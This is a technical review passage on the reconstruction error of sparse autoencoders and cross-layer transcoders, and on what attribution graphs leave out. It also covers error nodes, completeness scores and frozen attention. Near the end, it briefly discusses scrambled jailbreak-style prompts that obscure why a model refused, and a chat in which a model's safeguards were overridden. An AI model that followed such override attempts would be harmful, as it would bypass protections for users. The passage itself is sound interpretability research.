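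The argument for using the loss, or better the KL divergence, is that a replacement is meant to explain what the network does, and an error that changes no prediction is harmless for that purpose. Measures of output also put SAEs, transcoders and pruned neurons on the same scale, even when they reconstruct different things. Their weakness is that they average over tokens, most of which are easy. Suppose a splice leaves the predictions for 999 tokens in 1,000 unchanged and divides the probability of the correct token by about 150 on the remaining one. The loss rises by 5 on that token but by only 0.005 on average, which in the earlier illustration would count as 99.95 percent of the loss recovered. The average would hide the error even if that token determined whether the model refused a dangerous request.

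Researchers making a claim about how a network produces its outputs should use the KL divergence or the raw loss increase as the main measure. They should also report variance explained, because it shows when an SAE has preserved the outputs by distorting the activations. If they trained on one of these measures, they should say so, because that measure is no longer an independent check.

Reports also need to include L0, the number of features active on each token. The SAEs in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) recover around 94 to 98 percent of the loss, but with roughly 1,100 to 2,000 active features per token, far more than anyone could read through. In one comparison, an SAE trained on randomly selected data recovered 97.2 percent with 1,861 active features, and one trained on data selected another way recovered 94.4 percent with 1,371. No one can tell which method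 did better without a curve of loss against L0 for each. L0 also affects which features an SAE learns. According to work that Shi and colleagues review, too low a value makes SAEs merge features that tend to occur together, and too high a value produces muddled features of another kind.

A fair report of the earlier example, with invented figures where it had none, would read something like this: "Splicing the SAE into the residual stream at layer 12 raised the loss on web text from 2.00 to 2.20, with a KL divergence of 0.21. The SAE explained 85 percent of the variance, with 60 features active per token. Zero ablation at the same place gave a loss of 12.0, and mean ablation gave 7.0." Readers can use these figures to calculate either version of loss recovered, or a compute equivalent under whichever scaling curve they think is right. The report should also include the number of layers replaced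 at once.

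## How large is the gap in published work, and what does the missing part contain?

Published figures for the gap vary widely, mainly because researchers replace very different amounts of the network. OpenAI's 2024 measurement on GPT-4 covered a single point in the network, while Anthropic's 2025 measurements covered every MLP layer. Errors behave quite differently when all the layers are replaced together.

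### One autoencoder in GPT-4

For *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, OpenAI's researchers trained an SAE with 16 million features on 40 billion tokens. Its input was GPT-4's residual stream five-sixths of the way through the network, where they expected to find many features that were not yet specialized for predicting the next token. It was a TopK SAE, so its training loss was the squared error with no sparsity penalty. Only 7 percent of its features were dead, meaning they were never active in 10 million tokens. In Anthropic's largest SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet, about 65 percent of the 34 million features were dead.

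The drop to about a tenth of GPT-4's training compute, mentioned in the previous section, came from approximating only one vector per token at one depth while the rest of the model ran as usual. GPT-4 is now an old model and SAE training has changed since, so the number is mostly of historical interest.

The scaling law in the same paper has aged better. The researchers trained SAEs of many sizes until the error stopped improving, and then fitted this formula:

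$$L(n,k) = \exp\big(-0.50+0.26\ln k-0.017\ln n-0.042\ln k\,\ln n\big) + \exp\big(-1.32-0.085\ln k\big)$$

Here $n$ is the number of features, $k$ the number active on each token, and $L$ the squared error as a share of the error from always predicting the average activation. The first term, which contains $n$, shrinks towards zero as the SAE grows, but the second doesn't depend on $n$. With 128 active features, the second term equals $\exp(-1.32-0.085\ln 128)$, or about 0.18, so on this fit an SAE would leave 18 percent of the variance unexplained however many features it had. At 16 million features and the same $k$, the formula gives a total error of 0.23, and more than three-quarters of it comes from that second term.

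The constant's exact value is uncertain because it comes from extending a curve far beyond the SAEs that anyone trained. The formula also applies only when $k$ is small compared with the number of dimensions. The constant falls slowly as $k$ rises, from 0.20 with 32 active features to 0.16 with 512. Still, including a constant improved the fit substantially, though the researchers had been unsure whether there should be one. They suggested that activations might contain some other kind of structure, which in the extreme case would be plain noise.

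They also found that larger language models need larger SAEs to reach the same error at a fixed $k$, and that the error falls more slowly with SAE size than it does for smaller models. This makes it less likely that training a larger SAE will be enough to close the gap on the newest models.

### Replacing every MLP layer

The CLTs of Ameisen and colleagues approximate the outputs of all the MLP layers in a network. Their largest CLT for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, a normalized reconstruction error of about 11.5 percent and an L0 of 88. L0 here counts active features in all layers together, and 17 of the 18 layers have an MLP, so only about five features are active per layer. The largest CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, an error of 21.7 percent and an L0 of 235. The Haiku CLT had nearly twice the error despite having three times as many features and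 about five times as much training text (16 billion tokens against 3 billion). This fits OpenAI's finding about larger models. For both models, CLTs were still improving with size, so neither figure is the lowest error achievable.

These errors are averaged over layers and measured with the original network's activations as the CLT's input. When the largest CLT replaced every MLP in the 18-layer model, and so ran on the replacement model's own activations, the top token matched the original's on only 50 percent of the test prompts.

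How often a replacement agrees with the original depends heavily on the test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues took random short passages from the Pile, a public collection of text, leaving out its books, and kept those on which the original was right but less than 80 percent confident. The confidence limit removes easy tokens, such as the second half of a common word, on which even a poor replacement would agree with the original. On the remaining prompts, the CLT did better than both per-layer transcoders with the same total number of features and the model's own neurons with the weakly active ones set to zero.

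Since the original model is right on all of these prompts, agreeing with it means being right. The replacement therefore scores 50 percent on a test where the original scores 100. The selection of prompts exaggerates the difference, so this doesn't mean the replacement has lost half of the original's ability. If researchers choose passages on which one model was correct without being very sure, a second model of equal quality will also miss some of them. Agreement would presumably be higher on unfiltered text, which contains many easy tokens. But agreement on the top token can also hide damage, because the other probabilities can change a good deal while the top token stays the same. The 50 percent figure is for the 18-layer model and may not hold for Haiku, whose CLT has a much larger error.

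### How the errors compound

Why does an error of 11.5 percent per layer do so much damage? It is easiest to see with one ordinary transcoder per layer. Suppose that earlier replacements have shifted the residual stream at some layer from its true value $x$ to $x+\delta$. The transcoder's output then differs from the original MLP's output by

$$\text{TC}(x+\delta)-\text{MLP}(x) = \big[\text{TC}(x)-\text{MLP}(x)\big] + \big[\text{TC}(x+\delta)-\text{TC}(x)\big]$$

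The first bracket is the reconstruction error that papers usually report. The second is the transcoder's response to the inherited shift $\delta$. Training did not control this response, because the training inputs came from the original network and never contained $\delta$. The original MLP would also respond to a shifted input, but the transcoder may respond differently.

Thresholds can make this worse. A feature just below its threshold contributes nothing, but a small shift can switch it on and add its whole decoder vector to the stream, which gives the next layer a larger $\delta$. The attention layers also compute their patterns from the shifted stream, so they may bring in information from the wrong tokens.

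A replacement that causes only small errors at each layer on its own can still perform badly when all the layers run together. Suppose that each of the 17 replaced layers independently changes the top token on 4 percent of the prompts where it was still correct, and that no later layer repairs the mistake. The top token would then be correct on $0.96^{17}$, or about 50 percent, of prompts. This is a rough estimate, because real errors are not independent and later layers can correct some of them.

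This may affect CLTs a little less, because a feature in an early layer can write directly to much later ones, so the information passes through fewer approximations. But if an early feature wrongly becomes active, it also adds an error at every later layer it writes to.

### Transcoders in an image generator

Researchers have since taken the method beyond language. Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (*DifFRACT*, 2026) trained transcoders on FLUX.1, an open model that generates images by removing noise in several steps. Its first 19 blocks process the image and the prompt text in separate streams, which exchange information through attention, and the next 38 process the two together. Their circuit diagrams use one transcoder per stream in each of the first 16 blocks.

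Their comparison with SAEs measures the fit one layer at a time. At three depths, the transcoders had about the same error as SAEs with the same L0, or slightly less. The transcoders also needed information about the denoising step. Without it, those for the text stream had twice the error or required several times as many active features.

The finished pictures in the paper show what happens when a few features are changed. They don't measure how well FLUX.1 would run with all those MLPs replaced, because Mazur and colleagues put in a transcoder only at the layer containing the altered feature and left the other layers unchanged. The circuit diagrams give a partial idea of how much the transcoders miss. For features in the image stream, labelled features accounted for 46 percent of the traced influence and error terms for 30 percent. For features in the text stream, labelled features accounted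 for 84 percent. The 30 percent somewhat overstates the reconstruction error, because it includes influence that the tracing procedure stopped following to save time.

### Are SAE errors worse than random ones?

An error's length is a poor predictor of its effect. In 2024, Wes Gurnee compared sparse autoencoder (SAE) errors with random errors of the same length in GPT-2 small. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) later made an important correction to the test.

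Gurnee spliced an SAE reconstruction $\hat{x}$ into the residual stream and measured the KL divergence from the original predictions. Then Gurnee replaced the true activation $x$ with a random point at exactly the same distance from it:

$$x_{\text{random}} = x + \|x-\hat{x}\|\,u$$

where $u$ is a random direction of length one. Over 2 million tokens, the SAE reconstructions changed the predictions about 2 to 4.5 times as much as the random points did, depending on the layer. Gurnee called the errors pathological.

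Several simple explanations for the difference failed. Reconstructions tend to be too short, but correcting their length did not remove it. A few very poor reconstructions did not cause it either, since the whole distribution had shifted. Gurnee also considered that SAE errors at neighbouring tokens might reinforce each other, while random errors cancel out. But when only one token's activation changed, the SAE error still had more than twice the effect of the random error on the prediction at that token. For SAEs trained on the outputs of attention layers, the ratio was much smaller, between 0.9 and 1.7.

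The weak point was the random direction, because activations vary a lot along some directions and hardly at all along others, and a uniformly random direction is chosen without regard to this. GPT-2 small's residual stream has 768 dimensions. Suppose later layers respond to only 50 of them. On average, 50/768, or 6.5 percent, of a random error's squared length would be in those dimensions, and the rest would have no effect. An error made of real features might lie entirely within them.

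In an earlier attempt at a better baseline, Heimersheim and Mendel's *Interim research report*, each activation $x$ was moved towards another activation $x'$. Moving in the direction $x'-x$ partly erases $x$, which does a lot of damage for reasons unrelated to SAEs. (Heimersheim added a note in September 2024 expressing less confidence in that part of the report.) Lee and Heimersheim instead used the difference between two activations unrelated to $x$. In one version these were real activations from other text, and in the other they were random vectors with the same averages and correlations as real activations.

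Lee and Heimersheim reproduced Gurnee's result with the uniformly random baseline. Most of the difference went away with either of the new baselines. At layer 6, SAE errors changed the predictions about as much as one of the new baselines did, across SAEs with different values of L0. The match varied considerably between layers, and they could not explain why. Other papers sometimes omit this qualification and report only that the effect disappears.

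The correction changes only the comparison, so the gap, measured as the KL divergence after splicing in the SAE, is as large as before. If activations are sums of feature directions, the difference between two activations is a random mixture of real features, some added and some removed. So an SAE error seems to be about as harmful as a random change of the same length to the features the network uses. This is what one would expect if the error contains real features, and it is a good reason not to treat the error as harmless noise.

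Some evidence suggests that SAE features don't capture everything about a real activation, even in plausible combinations. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, built artificial activations out of SAE features. Real activations sit on a kind of plateau, where small changes hardly affect the later layers. The artificial ones had no such plateaus, although they behaved like real activations in a different sensitivity test. Because they were new combinations of features, not reconstructions, the experiment gives no direct evidence about reconstruction error.

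### The part that a linear map can predict

If an SAE's errors were just noise, nobody could predict them from the activation. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to do so with the simplest tool available, a linear map. They used published SAEs for two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B, Meta's open model. They fitted the map on 150,000 activations and tested it on 97,000 others. With $e(x) = x-\hat{x}$ for the error, the split is

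$$e(x) = \underbrace{Bx}_{\text{linear error}} + \underbrace{\big(e(x)-Bx\big)}_{\text{nonlinear error}}$$

where $B$ is the matrix that predicts the error best.

The map explained between 15 and 72 percent of the variance in the error, depending on the SAE, and often about half. Shrinkage doesn't fully explain this result. The Gemma reconstructions were about 10 percent too short, and a linear map could correct that by adding a little of $x$ back. But if the map did only that, $Bx$ would point in almost the same direction as $x$, and the cosine similarity between them was only about 0.5.

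Missing features would produce linear error. Suppose the SAE has no feature for some direction $d$. Whenever the network uses that direction, the error contains $d$ multiplied by its strength, and a linear map can estimate the strength by taking a weighted sum of the entries of $x$. If the SAE misses many features, the total error is still roughly linear in $x$. An SAE can also err by switching on a feature that isn't there. This depends on thresholds and on competition between features, which a linear map can't reproduce. The journal version, *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), proposes a category of "introduced error" for what the SAE itself adds. Some of the "missing part" may therefore never have been in the network, which makes the name slightly misleading.

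The two parts change differently as SAEs get wider. To measure what remains after both the SAE and the map have done their work, Engels and colleagues define

$$\text{FVU}_{\text{nonlinear}} = 1 - R^2\big(x,\ \hat{x}+Bx\big)$$

where $R^2$ is the share of the variance in $x$ that the sum captures. In the middle layers of the Gemma models, this quantity stayed roughly constant as the SAEs got wider at a fixed L0, while the linear error shrank. Take an invented example. An SAE leaves 30 percent of the variance unexplained, and the map predicts half of the error, so 15 percent remains. A wider SAE leaves 22 percent, and the map now predicts only 32 percent of the error, which again leaves 15 percent. All of the improvement came out of the linear part.

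Raising L0 did reduce the nonlinear error. In some other layers, the nonlinear error also fell slightly as width increased, though there were too few SAEs to be sure. When Engels and colleagues extrapolated the trend for the middle of Gemma 2 9B to much wider SAEs, the total error levelled off above the nonlinear error. If the extrapolation is right, some linear error would remain even in an extremely wide SAE.

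They then tested how much each part matters for the predictions by splicing in the reconstruction plus either the linear or the nonlinear error, and comparing each result with the reconstruction alone. Each part reduced the loss roughly in proportion to its size, though the linear part perhaps had a slightly larger effect than expected. The nonlinear error, which wider SAEs fail to remove, therefore matters for the predictions too.

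Engels and colleagues trained new SAEs on the linear and nonlinear parts separately, which tests whether the linear part is made of features that a bigger SAE would find. They started from an SAE with 16,000 features, for which the two parts were about equal in size. The new SAEs left 54 percent of the variance unexplained for the linear error and 59 percent for the nonlinear error. The features for the linear part also scored about 5 percentage points higher on interpretability, measured by how well a language model could predict from a description where each feature would be active. Both differences are in the expected direction, but they're rather small. More than half of the linear error's variance remained unexplained, so the linear error can't consist entirely of neat features that the first SAE missed.

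A different test separated the linear and nonlinear errors more clearly. If a vector is a sum of nearly perpendicular features, its squared length is close to the sum of their squared strengths, and Engels and colleagues argue that a linear function of the activation $x$ should then predict that squared length well. Across 329 SAEs, the prediction was almost perfect for the activation itself, and notably worse for the nonlinear error than for the linear error. A poor prediction is evidence that a vector isn't a simple sum of features, but it doesn't show what the vector contains instead.

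### Rare features, dense structure or poor training?

In *Examining Language Model Performance with Reconstructed Activations using Sparse Autoencoders*, Anders and Bloom listed several possible reasons why SAEs reconstruct activations imperfectly. SAEs may be right in principle, but researchers may train them badly, or the SAEs may need more active features per token. Part of the signal may be dense, meaning that it is present on most tokens and doesn't break up into rarely active features. Or the basic assumptions behind SAEs may be wrong.

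Rare features are surely part of what SAEs miss, since wider SAEs find new features and have lower error. Each rare feature contributes little overall, but there can be a great many of them. Suppose that 10 million features each occur once in a million tokens and account for 1 percent of an activation's variance when they do. An average token would have ten of them active, together accounting for 10 percent of the variance. An SAE that lacked all 10 million would therefore have a substantial error on nearly every token, even though each missing feature would be almost impossible to notice on its own.

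This account doesn't easily explain the constant term in OpenAI's scaling law, the nonlinear error that doesn't shrink with width, or where the errors occur. Larger SAEs mostly do badly on the same tokens as smaller ones. Engels and colleagues found that they could predict how badly a large SAE would do on a token by multiplying a smaller SAE's squared error on that token by a fixed number. If the extra features in larger SAEs mostly filled in separate rare concepts, one might expect the error to drop sharply on some tokens and stay the same on others. In addition, Gurnee found no correlation between how common a token was and how much worse than random the SAE error was.

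The limit on active features probably explains more of the constant than people sometimes assume. If the model has 200 features active on a token and the SAE can use only 60, the SAE has to leave most of them out. A larger dictionary helps only by offering features for common combinations, so that one active feature can represent two. The limit would explain why the constant in OpenAI's formula falls as $k$ rises, and why the nonlinear error falls as L0 rises. It would also make some of the error nonlinear, because which features the SAE leaves out depends on which others are active. Allowing more active features would reduce the error but make the result harder to interpret.

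Curved structure is another possibility. Engels and colleagues had earlier found circular representations in open language models, where a quantity corresponds to a position around a circle. An SAE can approximate a circle with features pointing in different directions. With eight evenly spaced features and only one active at a time, it would miss an average of 5 percent of the squared length. With 80 features, it would miss about 0.05 percent. Because this error shrinks quickly as the dictionary grows, a few circles can't explain an error that stays constant.

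A structure with many dimensions is much harder to cover. If positions vary smoothly in 20 dimensions, ten times as many features reduce the squared error by only about a fifth, which would be hard to tell from a constant on a graph of error against dictionary size. Dense linear structure is a plausible source of the linear error that seems to remain in very wide SAEs. Engels and colleagues suggest adding a small dense channel beside the sparse features to carry this structure. The channel would improve the reconstruction but would have no readable units.

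The role of the training objective is harder to judge. It accounts for a fair part of the loss gap after splicing, since Karvonen's output-based fine-tuning removed 20 to 50 percent of that gap. But a mismatch between squared error and the network's behaviour can't explain the constant in OpenAI's formula, because those SAEs were trained to minimize squared error. Shrinkage from a sparsity penalty can't explain it either, because TopK SAEs have no such penalty.

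A better encoder for the same dictionary would not reduce the error much. Engels and colleagues tested whether the encoder was picking the wrong features by keeping the decoder fixed and searching separately for a good combination of features for each activation, with the same number active. This reduced the unexplained variance by only 3 to 5 percent and left the nonlinear error almost unchanged.

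The dictionary itself could be at fault, even if its reconstruction score is good. *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* studied SAEs on a small transformer trained for arithmetic with remainders. The reconstruction loss levelled off by epoch 20, where an epoch is one pass through the training data, but SAEs trained from different random starting points kept becoming more alike for over 1,000 epochs. Many SAEs may therefore stop training before their features have settled. The same evidence suggests that longer training would not have reduced their reconstruction error much.

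Training on outputs also risks lowering the loss without recovering more of the features that the network uses. When Lee and Heimersheim moved activations increasingly far in the direction of an SAE's error, standard SAEs behaved much like their new baseline. With end-to-end SAEs, the predictions hardly changed at first, then changed abruptly at a distance of about 50, compared with an average distance of about 82 between two real activations. In the longer online version of *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, they suggest that end-to-end SAEs keep the KL divergence low by using directions that real activations seldom occupy. If so, the lower loss comes partly from putting the error where the network doesn't respond to it.

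## What do error nodes and frozen attention leave out of a circuit diagram?

When a CLT replaces every MLP layer, its errors compound, and the resulting model often predicts a different token from the original network. A diagram of that model would then explain the wrong answer. Ameisen and colleagues avoid this by building a corrected copy of the model for each prompt, so that its output always matches the original network's. They draw their diagrams, called attribution graphs, from this copy. The correction supplies the results of the computation that the CLT missed, and the copy takes its attention patterns from the original network, but neither the missed computation nor the attention patterns are explained.

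### Building a local replacement model

The corrected copy is the local replacement model. To build one, a researcher runs the original network on a single prompt and records every MLP output, attention pattern and normalization denominator. (The network divides the residual stream vector by this denominator, a measure of the vector's size, before a layer reads it.) The researcher then replaces the MLP layers with the CLT, as in the ordinary replacement model, but fixes the attention patterns and denominators at their recorded values. Finally, at each layer and token, the researcher adds back the CLT's reconstruction error as a constant vector.

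The output now matches because each layer's error is corrected before the next layer runs. The first replaced layer gets the same input as in the original network, so its reconstruction plus the error equals the true MLP output. The next layer therefore also gets the true input, and so on up to the last, so errors can't compound.

The local replacement model would match the original network just as exactly if the CLT were useless and always returned zero, because the error nodes, which are constants, would then supply the original MLP outputs in full. So an exact match is not evidence that anyone has understood the network. The important question is how much of the output comes from the features and how much comes from the constants.

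Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point and drifts away from it elsewhere. Each prompt needs its own error vectors and attention patterns. Even on the same prompt, the agreement holds only while nobody intervenes on the model. If a researcher suppresses a feature, the error vectors stay fixed, whereas the original network's MLP layers would respond.

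### Where error nodes came from

Marks and colleagues had already kept the error as a separate node in their sparse feature circuits, and they tested what happens without it. They trained SAEs on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of Pythia-70M and looked for the features behind subject-verb agreement. After "The athlete that the managers like", for instance, the model has to prefer "does" to "do". For a circuit $C$, they held every node outside it at its average value and calculated

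$$\text{faithfulness}(C) = \frac{m(C)-m(\emptyset)}{m(M)-m(\emptyset)}$$

where $m$ measures how strongly the model prefers one verb form to the other, $M$ is the full model and $\emptyset$ is a circuit with no nodes in it. A circuit that does as well as the full model scores 1.

Fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the performance, while about 1,500 neurons accounted for only half. But some of those nodes were error nodes, and an error node is a whole vector, which can carry far more information than a neuron. Marks and colleagues therefore considered the comparison unfair and repeated the test without the error nodes. Removing the residual-stream errors severely disrupted the model and limited how well any circuit could perform. Removing the MLP and attention errors did less harm.

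The residual-stream result suggests that errors shouldn't be judged by their size, since the SAE errors made up at most 15 percent of the variance. It doesn't carry over directly to CLT graphs, which contain only MLP errors, the less harmful kind in this experiment. Marks and colleagues also did the reverse test. When they removed a few features and left every error in place, the model could no longer choose the right verb. So the errors were not enough for the task by themselves, and the features were necessary.

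### How the edges are computed

An attribution graph has four kinds of node: the tokens of the prompt, the active features, the errors and the possible outputs. An edge shows how much one node directly contributes to another. If $a_s$ is the activation of a source feature $s$, its edge to a target $t$ is

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\,w_{s\to t}, \qquad h_t = \sum_s A_{s\to t}$$

The weight $w_{s\to t}$ adds up every direct route from the source's decoder vectors to the target's encoder vector, through the residual stream and through attention heads. The sum $h_t$ is the target's preactivation, its value before the threshold. If a feature for Texas has a preactivation of 5, the graph might split this into 3 from features for Dallas, 1.2 from a feature for "state" and 0.8 from an error node.

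The split works only because of the freezing. An attention head adds up vectors from earlier tokens, weighted by its attention pattern. With the pattern fixed, doubling the vectors doubles the result, so contributions add. Because the CLT has replaced the MLPs, the only nonlinearity left is each feature's own threshold. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), who describe in *circuit-tracer* an open-source library for making these graphs, point out that the direct effects are exact, while earlier gradient methods for SAE features gave lower-quality estimates. However, the edges are exact for the local replacement model, and researchers use interventions to test whether they also hold in the original network.

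An error node's edge to a target follows the same rule, with the error vector in place of the feature's activation and decoder. No edge leads into an error node, because the researcher got the vector by subtraction and the local replacement model has no step that calculates it from anything earlier. In the original network, the MLP computed the missing part from its input, but the graph leaves out those causes. A researcher who traces a feature back to an error node learns that something at that layer and token mattered, but not what it was or where it came from.

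### Two scores for the unexplained part

How much of a graph depends on error nodes? Ameisen and colleagues answer this with two scores, both of which start by turning edges into shares. They take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the edges into each node so that they add up to one. If the resulting matrix is $A$, with $A_{t,s}$ the share of $t$'s input that comes from $s$, then

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I-A)^{-1} - I$$

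adds up the influence along paths of every length. (The strength of a path is the product of its shares.) Anyone who follows the paths back from an output must end at a token or at an error node, because only these have no inputs. The replacement score is the proportion of the output's influence that goes back to tokens.

The completeness score looks at one step at a time. For each node that has inputs, it takes the share of input that doesn't come from error nodes, and then averages these shares, giving more weight to nodes that matter more for the output:

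$$\text{completeness} = \frac{\sum_t r_t\,(1-q_t)}{\sum_t r_t}$$

Here $q_t$ is the share of node $t$'s input that comes from error nodes, and $r_t$ is node $t$'s influence on the output. An output node's weight is its probability, or 1 if the graph has only one output.

Take a very small graph. The output gets 0.7 of its input from feature A and 0.3 from an error node. Feature A gets half of its input from a token and half from another error node. The only path from the token to the output has a strength of $0.5 \times 0.7$, so the replacement score is 0.35. For completeness, the output has a weight of 1 and A has a weight of 0.7:

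$$\frac{1\times 0.7 + 0.7\times 0.5}{1+0.7} = \frac{1.05}{1.7} \approx 0.62$$

Completeness is higher because it counts feature A's contribution to the output, even though half of A's own input is unexplained. The replacement score counts only influence that goes all the way back to the prompt, so it multiplies the shares along a path, while completeness averages them. If every node in a chain gets 80 percent of its input from the previous node and 20 percent from an error node, completeness is 0.8 at any length, but the replacement score is 0.64 after two steps and 0.41 after four.

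For one prompt, apparently "Examiner interviews are available via" (telephone), Ameisen and colleagues list these scores:

| Replacement model | Replacement score | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer transcoder | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Per-layer transcoders | 0.37 | 0.78 |

These numbers come from a single prompt, so they aren't typical values for either method. Averaging over their test prompts, Ameisen and colleagues also found that moving from per-layer transcoders to a CLT brought the largest improvement. Adding features helped too, but with diminishing returns.

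The nearly equal completeness scores suggest that the CLT was hardly better at explaining each node's immediate inputs on this prompt. Its higher replacement score seems to come mostly from shorter paths. For the Copenhagen prompt, the average path from a token to the output had 2.3 steps in the CLT graph and 3.7 in the per-layer graph. If every step kept a share equal to the completeness score, the replacement scores would be about $0.80^{2.3} = 0.60$ and $0.78^{3.7} = 0.40$, close to the figures in the table. The path lengths and the scores come from different prompts, so the agreement may be partly luck. A higher replacement score is an improvement only if the original network also takes the shorter paths.

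Neither score measures what would happen without the errors. Suppose a feature has a threshold of 4.5 and gets 4 from other features and 1 from an error node. The error supplies only a fifth of the input, but without it the feature would be inactive and everything that depends on it would change. The scores are also distorted because they use absolute values. If one error node contributes +3 to a feature and another contributes −3, they cancel out, but the scores count both as unexplained influence. So a replacement score of 0.61 doesn't mean that the features alone could produce 61 percent of the behaviour. Marks and colleagues' ablation test comes closer to measuring how much they could produce.

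### What pruning removes

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. To make it readable, Ameisen and colleagues rank the nodes by their influence on the output and keep the top nodes that account for about 80 percent of it. They then keep the edges responsible for about 98 percent of the remaining influence. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500.

When they score a pruned graph, they count the removed nodes as errors, which is a fair way to show the cost. For a prompt about an invented organisation, the International Advanced Security Group, the trade-off looked like this:

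| Share of influence kept | Nodes | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

The first cuts are cheap. Going from 236 nodes to 137 loses 4 points of completeness, but going from 55 to 27 loses 12.

Most readers see even smaller diagrams, in which researchers have kept only the nodes that seem important and grouped similar features into supernodes. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately don't score these diagrams, because they leave out necessary but dull parts, such as features on an addition prompt that only indicate that the text is about maths. This is reasonable, but it means that the 0.70 score applies to the pruned graph, not to the few boxes in a published figure. Marks and colleagues did score a small diagram, one of their agreement circuits, for which they set a high threshold for including nodes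 to keep the labelling manageable. It had 86 nodes and a faithfulness of 0.21.

Neuronpedia, a website where people can build these graphs, scores hand-made diagrams by stricter rules, according to *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025). Its replacement score counts only influence that passes through features the user has grouped, and its completeness score gives credit only for input from grouped features. Readers would learn a good deal more from a score like this beside each published figure than from the score of the graph behind it.

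### A refusal with no visible cause

On some prompts, most nodes in the most important part of the graph are error nodes. Ameisen and colleagues describe a malware request written with scrambled spelling and capitalization ("TAhT SEaRChEs"), which Claude 3.5 Haiku refused. The graph contained features related to refusal at the start of the reply. But almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace the refusal to anything in the request.

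The same method worked well on a clearly written request. Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia, which give off a toxic gas when mixed. Their graph led from features for the two chemicals to features for the danger of mixing them, and from there to features for harmful requests and for refusal. The method's trouble with the scrambled request therefore doesn't extend to all refusals. The CLT had probably been trained on little text like that request, and Ameisen and colleagues say the errors there may not be surprising. But the weakness matters for anyone who wants to use these graphs to study attacks on a model, because people who try to get around a model's safeguards often write strange prompts on purpose.

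A missing feature isn't always so easy to notice. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, studied a 14-turn conversation from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of chatbot conversations, in which the chatbot first refused, then complied, then produced repetitive nonsense. They ran this text through the open model Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and traced its activations with SAEs whose features describe a whole turn of the conversation. Working back from the nonsense, they found a feature for attempts to override safety rules, and then features for nuclear weapons and safety disclaimers in earlier turns. With ordinary SAEs, which describe one token at a time, they found no feature for such attempts. Instead, they found features for chemical names and for JSON, a data format, which had no sensible connection to the output.

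Der and colleagues selected the path by hand, and a more coherent explanation isn't necessarily more accurate. But the comparison suggests that when a dictionary lacks the right feature, some of the influence can be attributed to the wrong features. Replacement and completeness scores would count that influence as explained.

### What fixed attention patterns hide

Error nodes at least appear in the graph. The computation of attention patterns doesn't appear in it at all. A head compares the current token's vector with those of earlier tokens to decide how much to take from each. Write $\alpha_{c,c'}$ for the weight that token $c$ gives to token $c'$, and $V$ for the fixed matrix that the head applies to the information it moves. If the vectors change slightly, the head's output changes by approximately

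$$\delta o_c = \sum_{c'} \alpha_{c,c'}\,V\,\delta x_{c'} + \sum_{c'} \delta\alpha_{c,c'}\,V\,x_{c'}$$

The first sum is the effect of different information arriving from the same positions. The second is the effect of the head taking information from different positions. Freezing the attention patterns sets the second sum to zero, so the graph shows what information a head moved but not why the head moved it.

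Sometimes the whole explanation for an output is why the model attended to a particular word, which a circuit diagram with frozen attention leaves out. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which it completes with "Sally". Earlier research had found that small transformers do this with attention heads called induction heads, which look for an earlier occurrence of the current word, here "Aunt", and copy the word that followed it. The graph for Haiku has edges from "Sally" in the first sentence to the output "Sally", but it doesn't show that the model attended to the first "Sally" because it came after "Aunt". Ameisen and colleagues concede that this could be seen as a step backwards from earlier methods.

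The same problem arose when the researchers asked Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph traced the answer "B" to the letter itself and to a feature active on the tokens after "(b)", but it did not show how the model identified 1945 as correct. On further investigation, the researchers found three features that seem to be active on correct answers to multiple-choice questions, and interventions showed that these were crucial. They suspect that these features direct attention to the right option, but they describe much of this account as conjecture.

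Neither the replacement score nor the completeness score would reveal this problem. A graph whose only edge runs from "Sally" to the output would score 1 on both, because none of the input comes from an error node. The scores measure how well the CLT accounts for the MLPs, given the attention patterns.

Freezing attention can also make a word look unimportant. On the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the 18-layer model completes with "DAG", the word "National" had almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affected the attention patterns. A weak or missing edge is therefore poor evidence that a word doesn't matter. Hanna and colleagues note that later work has also begun to trace attention.

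### Can a partial graph still reveal a real mechanism?

Ameisen and colleagues reply that they found interesting mechanisms despite the error nodes, and that they claimed only a partial description. Lindsey and colleagues call their case studies existence proofs, meaning that they show a mechanism operates on a particular prompt, but not that it is common or the only one at work there. This reasoning is sound, because if features for Texas do help Haiku answer "Austin", that remains true even if the unexplained remainder contains a second route to the same answer or something that works against it. But the argument depends on the path being real in the original network, which the graph can't establish.

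The strength of this reply depends on how the researchers chose their examples. Lindsey and colleagues roughly estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They drew the published examples from these successes and call them a biased sample. They also chose prompts simple enough to avoid the worst problems with error nodes, but error nodes still contribute significantly to the published graphs. Ameisen and colleagues likewise concentrated on cases where attention wasn't central. Anthropic said in its announcement that the method captures only a fraction of Claude's computation, even on short, simple prompts.

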